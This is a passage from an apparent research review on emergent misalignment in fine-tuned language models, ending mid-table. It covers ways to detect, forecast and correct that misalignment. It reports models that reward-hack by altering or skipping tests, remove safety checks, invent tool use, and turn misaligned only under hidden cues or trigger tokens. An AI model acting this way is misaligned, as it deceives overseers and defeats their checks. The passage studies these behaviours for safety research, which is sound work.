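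Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and a shift towards bad characters could happen together. They argue that the toxic persona latent might reflect either a switch to a villain or a failure to maintain any coherent character. To distinguish the two, they asked the original models to play toxic characters. These models gave low ratings to questions about care and fairness, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated those questions highly when playing no role, which a simple switch to a villain would not produce.

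However, Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with a small amount of training on correct answers. This is easier to explain if the original characters were still there than if the earlier training had eroded them. Repeating the questionnaire after this retraining would show whether the models also regain their ability to keep characters apart.

### Misalignment of different kinds

If the persona account is right, different latents should lead to different kinds of bad behaviour. The usual test cannot check this because it gives only one misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the EMERGE benchmark, which measures eight behaviours separately: abuse, hostility to humans, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).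 It has 3,202 test items and leaves out any on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on bad medical advice is not tested on medical advice.

Some models hallucinate or deceive often even before fine-tuning, so the benchmark measures each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 0% to 20% gives Δ = 0.2. A rise from 60% to 80% is the same number of percentage points but gives 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

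Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, for 104 combinations. The eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study were a good guide to how misaligned a model was overall, but a poor guide to which misaligned behaviours it showed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours measured. On average, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the eight questions but still raised discrimination by 0.18. Deception rose in every model.

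These results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that training data affects the kind of misalignment as well as its extent. They do not show that latents are responsible, because EMERGE measures only behaviour. The persona account has not explained why some models are so much more susceptible than others. The average change was 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since its results on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. In Qwen3.8, the small additions to the weights may not have reached the parts of the network that carry information between tokens.

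Misalignment rates also depend on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data, and found misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on unpopular artistic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet-themed material. A rate of around 10% in one experiment therefore means little without a control scored in the same way. The Bonn team had such a control for its synthetic documents.

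Misalignment from harmless training data is especially hard for the persona account to explain. Odd tastes might suggest an eccentric character to the model, but not obviously a malicious one. A loss of the assistant's usual character would explain the result more directly, as would general damage from unfamiliar data. Measuring the persona latents in these models could help test the account, since misalignment without any rise in their activation would be evidence against it.

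Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on a different mix of models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test one against another. Their 104 combinations provide a common set of outcomes for such a test. Researchers could measure the persona latents, the distances between latents and the separation of characters in each model, then use each measure to predict the eight behaviours in held-out combinations. The persona account would gain support if its latents predicted the type of misbehaviour better than the subject of the training data does.

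## Whether internal signals warn of emergent misalignment before tests do

If the toxic persona latent's activation rises before a model gives any bad answers on the standard test, developers could examine that model more closely before releasing it. To check whether this happens, Wang and colleagues diluted the bad training data until the test no longer detected the data's effect.

### Small amounts of bad data

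Researchers trained two series of GPT-4o models on 6,000 examples each, varying how many were bad. One series used a mixture of secure and insecure code, and the other a mixture of correct and subtly wrong health advice. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but not until 75% of the code was insecure. In both series, the activation of the toxic persona latent had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples (300) were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the standard misalignment test.

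The size of this lead depends partly on the test. The team's grader was stricter than the one in the original emergent misalignment study. It counted an answer as misaligned only if the answer showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a wish for more power that implied no harm did not count. A looser grader might have picked up a change sooner. The lead also depends on the choice of latent. The sarcasm latents changed smoothly with the share of bad data but were less effective at revealing it.

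A narrower black-box test also gave an earlier sign. The team ran a wider set of tests on the code models and subtracted the scores of a model trained only on secure code, because some problems, such as hallucination, increase after any fine-tuning. The score for vulnerable code rose above this baseline before the other scores did. The paper describes this as slightly earlier than broad misalignment, which suggests that the latent still gave the earlier warning, but it does not directly compare the latent with the vulnerable-code test. Testers who know what is in the training data would probably check for insecure code anyway.

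### A model that cheats on coding tests

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed automatic checks by altering the checks, skipping them or writing in the expected results. They also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning, because its grader did not detect the tampering. Both models scored 0% for misalignment on the standard test.

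The toxic persona latent was still more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in a comparison model trained on honest answers, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models. The team calls this suggestive evidence of an early warning.

Targeted black-box tests found the problem as well. The team suspected that reward hacking might lead to subtler bad behaviour and wrote three tests for it:

- Some questions required a tool that the model did not have, and the test measured how often it confidently gave an answer anyway.
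- In other scenarios, the model could remove a safety check to make a system more efficient.
- A third set asked about events after the end of the model's training data.

The cheating GPT-4o did substantially worse than its honest counterpart on all three tests, and o3-mini did worse on the first two. These results showed how the models would behave, whereas the latent had shown only that something had changed. Steering the original GPT-4o with the latent made it remove more safety checks and invent more facts, but did not make it claim to have used missing tools. Among the latents the team tried, a different one, which responds to characters who lie, had the second-largest effect on these false claims.

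Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without the test prompts to see how much knowing the bad behaviour in advance had helped. They ranked 2.1 million latents by how much each one's activation had risen on 100 random examples from each of nine bad training sets. The toxic persona latent came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the other six did not reach the top 1,000.

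An auditor who read the texts that activate the top 100 latents might therefore have become suspicious without knowing about emergent misalignment. But they would still have had to decide which latents mattered, and the team does not know how well its steering step would work without the test prompts.

### Questions dressed up like the training data

Dubiński and colleagues also diluted bad data, but they looked for hidden misalignment by changing the prompts. In one experiment they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat requests and helpful answers from GPT-4.1. On the eight standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code.

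They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code. With 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Even models trained on 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers under this prompt, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

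In the second experiment, the good and bad training data were both recipes. Fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the team changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. For a question about making quick money, adding "in the maritime industry" raised the rate from 0% to 4.3%. The model's TruthfulQA score did not fall, whereas GPT-4o trained only on insecure code had become less truthful.

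Once testers know the right cue, finding the problem takes little effort. If 22.3% of answers are misaligned, the chance that ten independent answers are all acceptable is

(1 − 0.223)¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

so ten answers would expose the model about 92% of the time. The difficulty lies in thinking of the cue. Dubiński's team knew what the training data contained, as a developer usually would, but an outside auditor might not. The choice of question matters too. For some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined, and the team confirmed this by training six models at each of three shares. A model with more bad data is therefore not always easier to catch on a particular question.

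### How far the two results agree

Dubiński and colleagues found bad behaviour in models that had passed the standard questions, which makes it more plausible that the latent's early rise in Wang's models was a real warning of misalignment. However, neither team applied both methods to the same models, and Dubiński's team had no access to the activations of its GPT models.

The composition of the data also differed. In Wang and colleagues' code mixture, the good and bad answers both responded to coding requests, so the request gave the model little indication of which to write. In Dubiński's mixtures, the request did provide a cue, because either code requests had bad answers and chat requests had good ones, or fish dishes were poisonous and other dishes were safe. A model trained on such data could learn to behave badly only when it sees the cue.

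If a persona appears only with a cue, the latent might not rise to warn of it without that cue. Wang's team measured the latent on prompts chosen to bring out general misalignment, none of which contained a coding template. The early rise at 5% suggests that some change was present even on those prompts. In Dubiński's models, the latent might rise only under the coding prompt, in which case a developer would need the same cue for the internal test as for the black-box test. Measuring the latent in such models with and without the template would settle this.

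### Which prompts bring misalignment back

A developer with thousands of possible system prompts cannot sample many answers to each one. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations can show which prompts deserve attention. The models had been trained with inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the training examples an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when the model is deployed.

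The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice. Every training example began with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." After training, the 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Prompts asking for risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate.

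To predict the strength of each prompt, the researchers compared the activations it produced with those from training. The score is

s = average over questions of cos(h, m)

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, and m is the average activation at that point over the training examples. They calculated this score for 18 system prompts and compared it with the rate of misaligned answers on a separate set of questions.

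They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the prompts. If there are n prompts and d is the difference between a prompt's two ranks, then without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four prompts rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by activation score and 1, 3, 2, 4 by misalignment rate. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

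The researchers compared this score with text similarity, measured with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. They also tested a second behaviour, in which models learned to write in capital letters under an instruction to do so. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
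| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity fails on capital letters partly because a prompt such as "Do not write in uppercase" is worded like the training instruction but means the opposite. The activations evidently reflect more than the wording, but their advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation. According to a caption, they did this on held-out prompts, but the paper lists only one set of prompts for each behaviour. They may therefore have chosen the layer and measured the result on the same prompts, which would favour the activations.

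The comparison also omits the most obvious black-box method, sampling a few answers to each prompt. If one prompt produces misaligned answers 40% of the time and another 5%, ten answers to each would usually show which is worse. The activation score needs only one run of the model on each of about 50 questions, without generating answers, so it would use much less compute than a large sample. A fair test would compare it with sampling that uses the same amount of compute.

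Some of the 18 prompts openly ask for bad behaviour, so even a model without the bad training might respond badly to them. But the correlations use the total rate of misaligned answers, not the increase over the original model. Kwon and colleagues also point out that their results are correlational and cover only two behaviours in one model family. They did not test whether changing the activations would change how strongly a prompt brings misalignment back.

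### Working out what a model was trained to do

An auditor may have no suspect behaviour in mind and no access to the training data. For this situation, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. It needs both the original and the fine-tuned model and works in three steps:

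1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, subtract their activations at each of the first five tokens and average the differences.
2. Insert an average difference into a short prompt and see which words the model predicts next.
3. Steer the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answers ordinary requests, and read the results.

In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the team steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it generated text about doubling the user's returns.

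The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could send a few prompts to both models before guessing what the training had been for. Other agents had only normal answers to the same ordinary requests and could send up to 50 prompts. A separate model graded each guess from 1 to 5. Of the 33 fine-tuned models, 20 had been trained on false facts, six on bad advice that made them broadly misaligned, six to play a word-guessing game and one to express a love of cats.

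| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher (%) | Models with grade 4 or higher (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

This is a large advantage over an agent that had ten times as many prompts. But for the misaligned models, a grade of 2 required only that the agent name the subject of the training data or notice that the advice was bad, so an agent could earn it by identifying medical data without finding anything wrong. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

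Minder and colleagues warn that narrow training makes the task unusually easy. Every training example shares a subject, so a model can reduce its error by representing that subject even when it reads unrelated text. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the trace. With equal numbers of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. They ran this test on models trained on false facts, and the result may not fully apply to models trained on bad advice. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

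These results make it less certain that the toxic persona latent would give a warning in a real training run. Wang and colleagues mixed their 5% of bad examples with good examples on the same subject, in a set of only 6,000. They also knew which latent to watch, which should make a weak signal easier to detect than it was for Minder's agent. Neither study mixed a few hundred bad examples into a large and varied training set and then looked for the signal.

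### Forecasts before fine-tuning

Developers would save more effort if they could predict misalignment before training a model. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent and measured how well the steered model predicted the answers in each training set. Steering reduced the prediction error on all the sets of wrong advice and increased it on almost all the sets of correct advice. The change in error therefore indicates whether a set would strengthen the persona.

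This test scored 0.82 at telling wrong advice from correct advice on single examples, and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 examples. The score measures how well a ranking places wrong advice ahead of correct advice, and a random ranking scores about the share of advice that is wrong. In the advice subjects, the team had made two sets of wrong answers for every set of correct ones, so a random ranking would score about 0.67 if the test included them all. The test predicts whether the advice is wrong, not how misaligned the model will become, and a language model could make the same prediction by checking the advice, without access to activations.

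Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly. They worked with two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the activation a for each test question and calculated

(a·d)²

for 150 directions d taken from randomly chosen activations. They then fitted a simple formula that used these numbers to predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be after fine-tuning on risky financial advice or insecure code.

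The formula explained between 20% and 50% of the variation on questions it had not been fitted to. Activations from the base model, before any chat training, also predicted the scores. Results this good were highly unlikely when the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions. Some of the differences between questions therefore come from how the model represents them before any bad training.

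However, fitting the formula requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer can use it to choose which further questions to ask, but not to decide whether to train the model. The formula also doesn't predict which training sets cause the most harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that different narrow datasets led to different patterns of scores, so the original model does not determine everything.

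Training error was also informative. The researchers trained one of the Qwen models on the financial advice with different learning schedules, which set the step size at each stage of training. Runs that fitted the training data more closely gave more misaligned answers. The correlation between training error and the alignment score was 0.83 on 24 of the original emergent misalignment questions and 0.84 on 320 questions about harm. Developers already have the training error, so a forecast from internal signals would have to improve on it. However, they can use training error only to compare runs on the same data, because a low error on correct advice is no cause for concern.

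### Screening the training data

Internal signals can also identify the training examples that cause unwanted behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) builds on influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The usual version measures the effect on a particular answer and often picks out examples worded like that answer. Concept Influence instead measures the effect on a direction in the activations, such as one for "evil", so it can find examples with a similar meaning.

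Both methods require gradients for every training example. Kowal and colleagues showed mathematically that two faster methods are rough approximations of theirs. The simplest, called the vector filter, scores an example by

v·a

where v is the concept's direction and a is the activation for the training answer. The other, projection difference, first lets the model write its own answer, with activation a′, and uses

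v·(a − a′)

If a training answer has a component of 4 along the direction and the model's own answer has 3.5, the projection difference is 0.5. If a second example has components of 3 and 0, its difference is 3. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, while projection difference ranks the second higher. The second is more likely to change the model, because the model already writes answers much like the first.

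On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and influence functions took 1,161. Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter 57.

The researchers tested the rankings on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad, including insecure code and wrong medical advice. They scored every example, removed those with the highest scores, trained Qwen2.5 7B on the rest and had a judge rate how evil the model's answers were. Removing these examples substantially reduced the rating, while training only on the highest-scoring examples raised it. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, and the faster methods often matched influence functions. The results were largely similar for Llama 3.1 8B and for sycophancy.

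Influence functions also need access to the model, so outperforming them doesn't show how much activations add to a black-box method. The black-box method to compare against is a language model that reads each example and marks the bad ones. It would probably do well on openly bad medical advice. Internal scores could add more where examples look harmless individually, or where some bad examples do much more damage than others, as Kowal and colleagues observed.

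### False alarms

The evidence on false alarms is better for the toxic persona latent than for the other methods, but still limited. The increase in its activation perfectly separated Wang and colleagues' misaligned models from their aligned ones. For some latents, the average activation on a single test prompt was enough to separate them. Prompts that can bring out misalignment worked better than unrelated instructions. However, the team had used some of these misaligned models to select the latents, so the result does not show how well the latents would classify new models.

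The latent's activation also stayed fairly low in models fine-tuned on human-written data, including ordinary code, naturally vulnerable code, and good and bad maths answers. Some of these models had high misalignment scores, but their answers were often garbled. Among models that stayed coherent, the safety-trained ones gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, so the low activation was arguably accurate in these cases.

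The helpful-only version of GPT-4o already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with a personal problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the rate up to threefold while the answers remained coherent. If the latent's activation stayed low there too, an alarm based on it would have missed dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing exposed.

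Using the latent to monitor live conversations would create a different kind of false alarm. It activates more strongly on a jailbreak that asks for a bad character than on an ordinary prompt 96% of the time, but it also activates strongly on passages that users paste in and describe as offensive. A moderator asking for help with abusive messages could therefore trigger an alarm even though the model was behaving well.

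The published results for the other methods give less information about false alarms. A rank correlation shows whether the worst prompts rank highest, but not how many harmless prompts would exceed a threshold. The grades for Minder's agent reflect how often it identified a real training purpose, so they don't show how often it would suspect a bad purpose in a model that had none.

The separation in Wang's experiments was perfect, but the false-alarm rate remains very uncertain because only nine of the training sets were good data, eight of correct advice and one of secure code. If f is the true false-alarm rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms in nine independent models is (1 − f)⁹, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.28. A rate of up to 28% is therefore compatible with a perfect result. At that rate, a company with 950 good models would have to investigate about 266 of them unnecessarily.

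## Correcting emergent misalignment through model internals and through training data

A developer who finds that fine-tuning has made a model misaligned has to repair the model or retrain it differently. Four measures help to compare the possible fixes. The first is how often the model still gives misaligned answers to the standard questions. The second is how often it does so when the prompt contains cues from the training data, such as the coding template that exposed misalignment in Dubiński's models. The third is whether the model keeps the narrow skill it learned. In these experiments, writing insecure code stands in for a useful skill that comes with an unwanted side effect. The fourth is whether the fix requires access to the model's internals.

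### Taking the persona out of the activations

Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models by steering against the toxic persona latent. Steering doesn't change the weights, so a developer would have to keep steering for as long as the model is in use. Removing the persona during training could avoid this. In concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from Casademunt and colleagues, a person interprets a model's latents and picks the unwanted ones to ablate during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, credit the method with cutting emergent misalignment about tenfold in two open models and with balancing alignment and task performance better than their own behavioural fix. They also note that every new model needs its own SAE and someone to interpret it.

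Nadaf found the directions to remove without an SAE. The Qwen model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described a careful speaker. The words of the answers were identical, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the few directions that accounted for most of this difference and removed all of them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This extends the ablation formula to several perpendicular directions:

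x' = x − (x·r₁)r₁ − (x·r₂)r₂ − …

With r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 4, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5).

Removing the persona directions cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate almost unchanged. The persona directions overlapped considerably with the direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, so Nadaf worried that removing them might work by disturbing that character. Nadaf then took the overlap out of the persona directions and repeated the experiment, and the rate was still 0.0%.

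The model's tendency to give the kind of advice in its training data also disappeared, falling from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nadaf had decided in advance to accept a loss of no more than 0.05. The tendency score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so any fix that makes answers better aligned in general will lower it. Nadaf also suggests that being a reckless adviser on one subject may itself be part of the persona. Either way, the experiment does not show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour while the ablation blocks broad misalignment.

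Ablating the persona direction during training worked much better than steering away from it. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, steering away roughly doubled misalignment, perhaps because training offset the steering. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to fit when the component along the persona direction is 3. If steering subtracts 3 from every activation, training has to raise the component to 6 to compensate, and it stays at 6 when the steering stops. Ablation sets the component to 0 whatever training does, so training can't reduce its error by strengthening the component.

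Timing also matters. When Nadaf removed the same directions from the activations of an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only 36%. Changing the weights worked even less well. Blocking weight updates along the persona directions during training left the misalignment rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Three edits to the weights after training also failed. One subtracted the persona's share of the weight changes from fine-tuning, but that share was only 0.3% of the total.

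Another edit cleared the persona directions from the weights that write into the activations. To test whether the persona had gone or was only hidden, Nadaf steered the edited model towards it. Misalignment began at the same steering strength as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what came back lay within the directions that the edit was meant to clear. A prompt resembling those used in inoculation also moved the edited model back towards misaligned answers.

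All three edits used the same method to turn directions in the activations into changes to the weights, so a different method might succeed. One author conducted the whole study, using a single 14-billion-parameter model.

### Retraining on good answers

Wang and colleagues also tried a fix that doesn't use the latents. They took the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure coding answers and trained it further on secure ones. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which the team describes as a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead of secure code reduced the share to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some were still slightly above their original levels at the end of the experiment.

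The model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on good health advice. The team suggests that data from the original subject undoes more of the bad training, while data from another subject mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading. Developers would therefore use data from the original subject to remove the narrow skill and data from another subject to keep it.

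Neither result shows how the retrained models respond to cues from the bad training. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat requests with helpful answers. After training on 10,000 of these, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions and scored about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. With the coding system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

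This rate is small, at about ten of the 2,400 answers the team sampled (100 to each of eight questions from three models). However, those answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, and the team found similar behaviour with a different set of harmless data and with DeepSeek-V3.1. Cues matter far more before any retraining. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the standard questions and 65% when the prompts resemble coding tasks.

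Dubiński and colleagues think that a model can reduce its training error either by changing how it behaves in general or by learning to behave differently in a particular context. Training on chat data pushes the model to undo the general change but has little bearing on the context-specific one, because none of the chat requests look like the coding tasks. Secure code might therefore remove the context-specific behaviour better than chat data. Testing Wang's retrained models with the coding prompt would show whether it does.

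The gap can be much larger in realistic training. The same paper describes experiments by Anthropic researchers on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment on chat-like tests to zero, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained when the models worked as agents using tools.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

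The fixes so far either change the model's activations or add good data. Inoculation prompting, the method used on Kwon's models, keeps the bad data but adds a prompt, only during training, that asks for the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a simple case by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

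Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on reward hacking and on unpopular tastes in art and music. The models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on, even without the prompt, and did about as well as other fine-tuned models on general tests. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment fell from roughly 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

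A prompt's effect depends on its content, and sometimes on small differences in wording. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked, but a similar prompt saying only that the model writes code did not, and neither did a meaningless string. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil. Tan and colleagues suggest that the right prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

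In the invented example from the persona account, one piece of insecure code raised the malicious character's weight from 1% to about 34%, because that character was 50 times as likely as the assistant to write it. If the system prompt asks for malice, an obedient assistant would write much the same code, so the ratio would be lower. If it fell to 2, one example would raise the weight only from 1% to about 2%.

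Tan's team also tried the method on a hidden trigger. They trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers to prompts that contained a special token and 6,000 secure answers to prompts without it. A system prompt describing the model as malicious only when it sees "an unusual token" largely prevented the trigger from working. The developer therefore has to suspect that a trigger exists, but doesn't need to know what it is or which examples are bad.

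Misalignment is still easy to trigger in inoculated models, though. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt saying the model writes insecure code could bring the broad misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that even well-meaning prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could do the same. Depending on the system prompt, up to 31% of the inoculated GPT-4.1 models' answers were misaligned. Except for the prompt that openly asked for malice, these prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

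Another experiment used a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question includes a particular formatting instruction. The inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", suppressed the character in nine of ten training runs when the models were tested without a system prompt. When the inoculation prompt was restored, those models called themselves Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Some of them also did so, less reliably, when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the character in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the character back, so the results depend heavily on the wording.

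Two changes to the training data reduced the misalignment that appeared when the inoculation prompt was restored. The first was to train the model on answers it had written itself under that prompt. With the prompt restored, GPT-4.1 trained on its own false trivia answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on answers from a Qwen model. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite prompts. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

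The second change was to include in the training data the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers with it. When the researchers deleted the reasoning text and kept only its empty markers, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement did not come from the content of the reasoning.

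Dubiński and colleagues use these results to explain why Anthropic has had more success with inoculation. Anthropic's researchers reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. The company has begun using inoculation to train Claude. Dubiński's experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so it is still uncertain how much conditional misalignment inoculation leaves in that setting.

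### Stopping before the misalignment appears

A developer may not need to change the data if the model learns the narrow skill before it becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They saved copies during training, gave each copy the openings of 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the completions for alignment. They looked for the latest insecure-code copy whose scores did not differ significantly from those of its secure-code counterpart.

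They measured how much of the narrow skill each copy had learned with

(S₀ − S) / (S₀ − S₁)

where S₀ is the security of the model's code before training, S is its security in the saved copy and S₁ is its security at the end. If the score starts at 90, ends at 10 and stands at 20 in the saved copy, the model has learned 70/80, or 87.5%, of the habit.

Misalignment appeared in only seven training runs, across five of the models, and only two models showed it in both runs. In those seven runs, the chosen copies had learned 93% of the habit on average. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two 75% and 87%. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93.3% by step 8 of 40, and its alignment scores fell sharply soon afterwards.

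Misalignment caused by training on reckless medical advice was much harder to fix. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task, and early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while preserving 90% of the task. The researchers think this is because bad medical advice is much closer in meaning to questions about harm than insecure code is. Drake and Eberstadt reached a similar conclusion from distances inside Qwen models. If such distances, measured before training, could predict which datasets allow early stopping, developers could use the internal explanation to choose a fix. Nobody has tried this across many datasets.

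The code results may look better than they are for two reasons. First, a copy counts as safe if its scores don't differ significantly from those of the version trained on secure code, but 720 completions may be too few to detect a small difference. Second, the copies can respond to cues. Under adversarial prompts, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the secure-code version, but the copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model.

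The method needs saved copies of the model, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of its default. The gap in alignment scores between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of the narrow habit.

### Training the model to ignore a cue

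Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt in the same way whether or not something else surrounds it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used it to repair inoculated models. They began with three open models that had learned from harmful data with an inoculation prompt, and then:

1. They collected 200 answers from each inoculated model without a system prompt, when it usually behaved well.
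2. They put the inoculation prompt back in front of the same questions.
3. They trained the model to give its earlier answers anyway.

For a question q, an inoculation prompt w and an earlier answer y, this training reduces

−log p(y | w, q)

which is small when the model is likely to give the good answer despite the prompt. Misalignment with the inoculation prompt restored fell to nearly zero in all three models and stayed near zero without it. The models also resisted paraphrases of the prompt and indirect attempts to bring back the bad behaviour. Each test used only 40 answers, however, and a model that gives misaligned answers 7% of the time would produce none in 40 about once in 20 tries.

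This method makes a model's answers match, so it needs no access to activations. Gautam and colleagues also studied versions that match activations or attention patterns instead, and these did better at stopping models from agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestions. But they increased distress when a user kept rejecting the model's answers. Gemma 3 27B showed strong signs of distress in 62.4% of its replies after 20 rejections on ordinary chat prompts. Training on answers reduced this to 0%, while the three versions that used internal signals raised it to between 85% and 90%. The researchers argue that aligning activations works when a short piece of text causes the problem, but not when the problem builds up over a whole conversation. On inoculated models, they tested only the version that uses answers.

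Consistency training works here partly because the developer wrote the inoculation prompt and so knows which cue to train against. When bad examples have slipped into a large training set, the cue may be unknown. The similarity score that Kwon and colleagues used to rank trigger prompts might help to find candidates, in which case developers would be using internal signals to guide an otherwise behavioural fix.

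### How the fixes compare

The table summarises results from different models, questions and graders, so differences between rows do not show which fix is better.

| Fix | Misalignment on standard questions | Misalignment with cues | Narrow behaviour | Needs internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering against persona latents | Reduced | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | About a tenth of the usual rate | Unknown | Better trade-off than early stopping | Yes |
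| Removing persona directions during training | 27.7% to 0.0% | Unknown | Lost | Yes |
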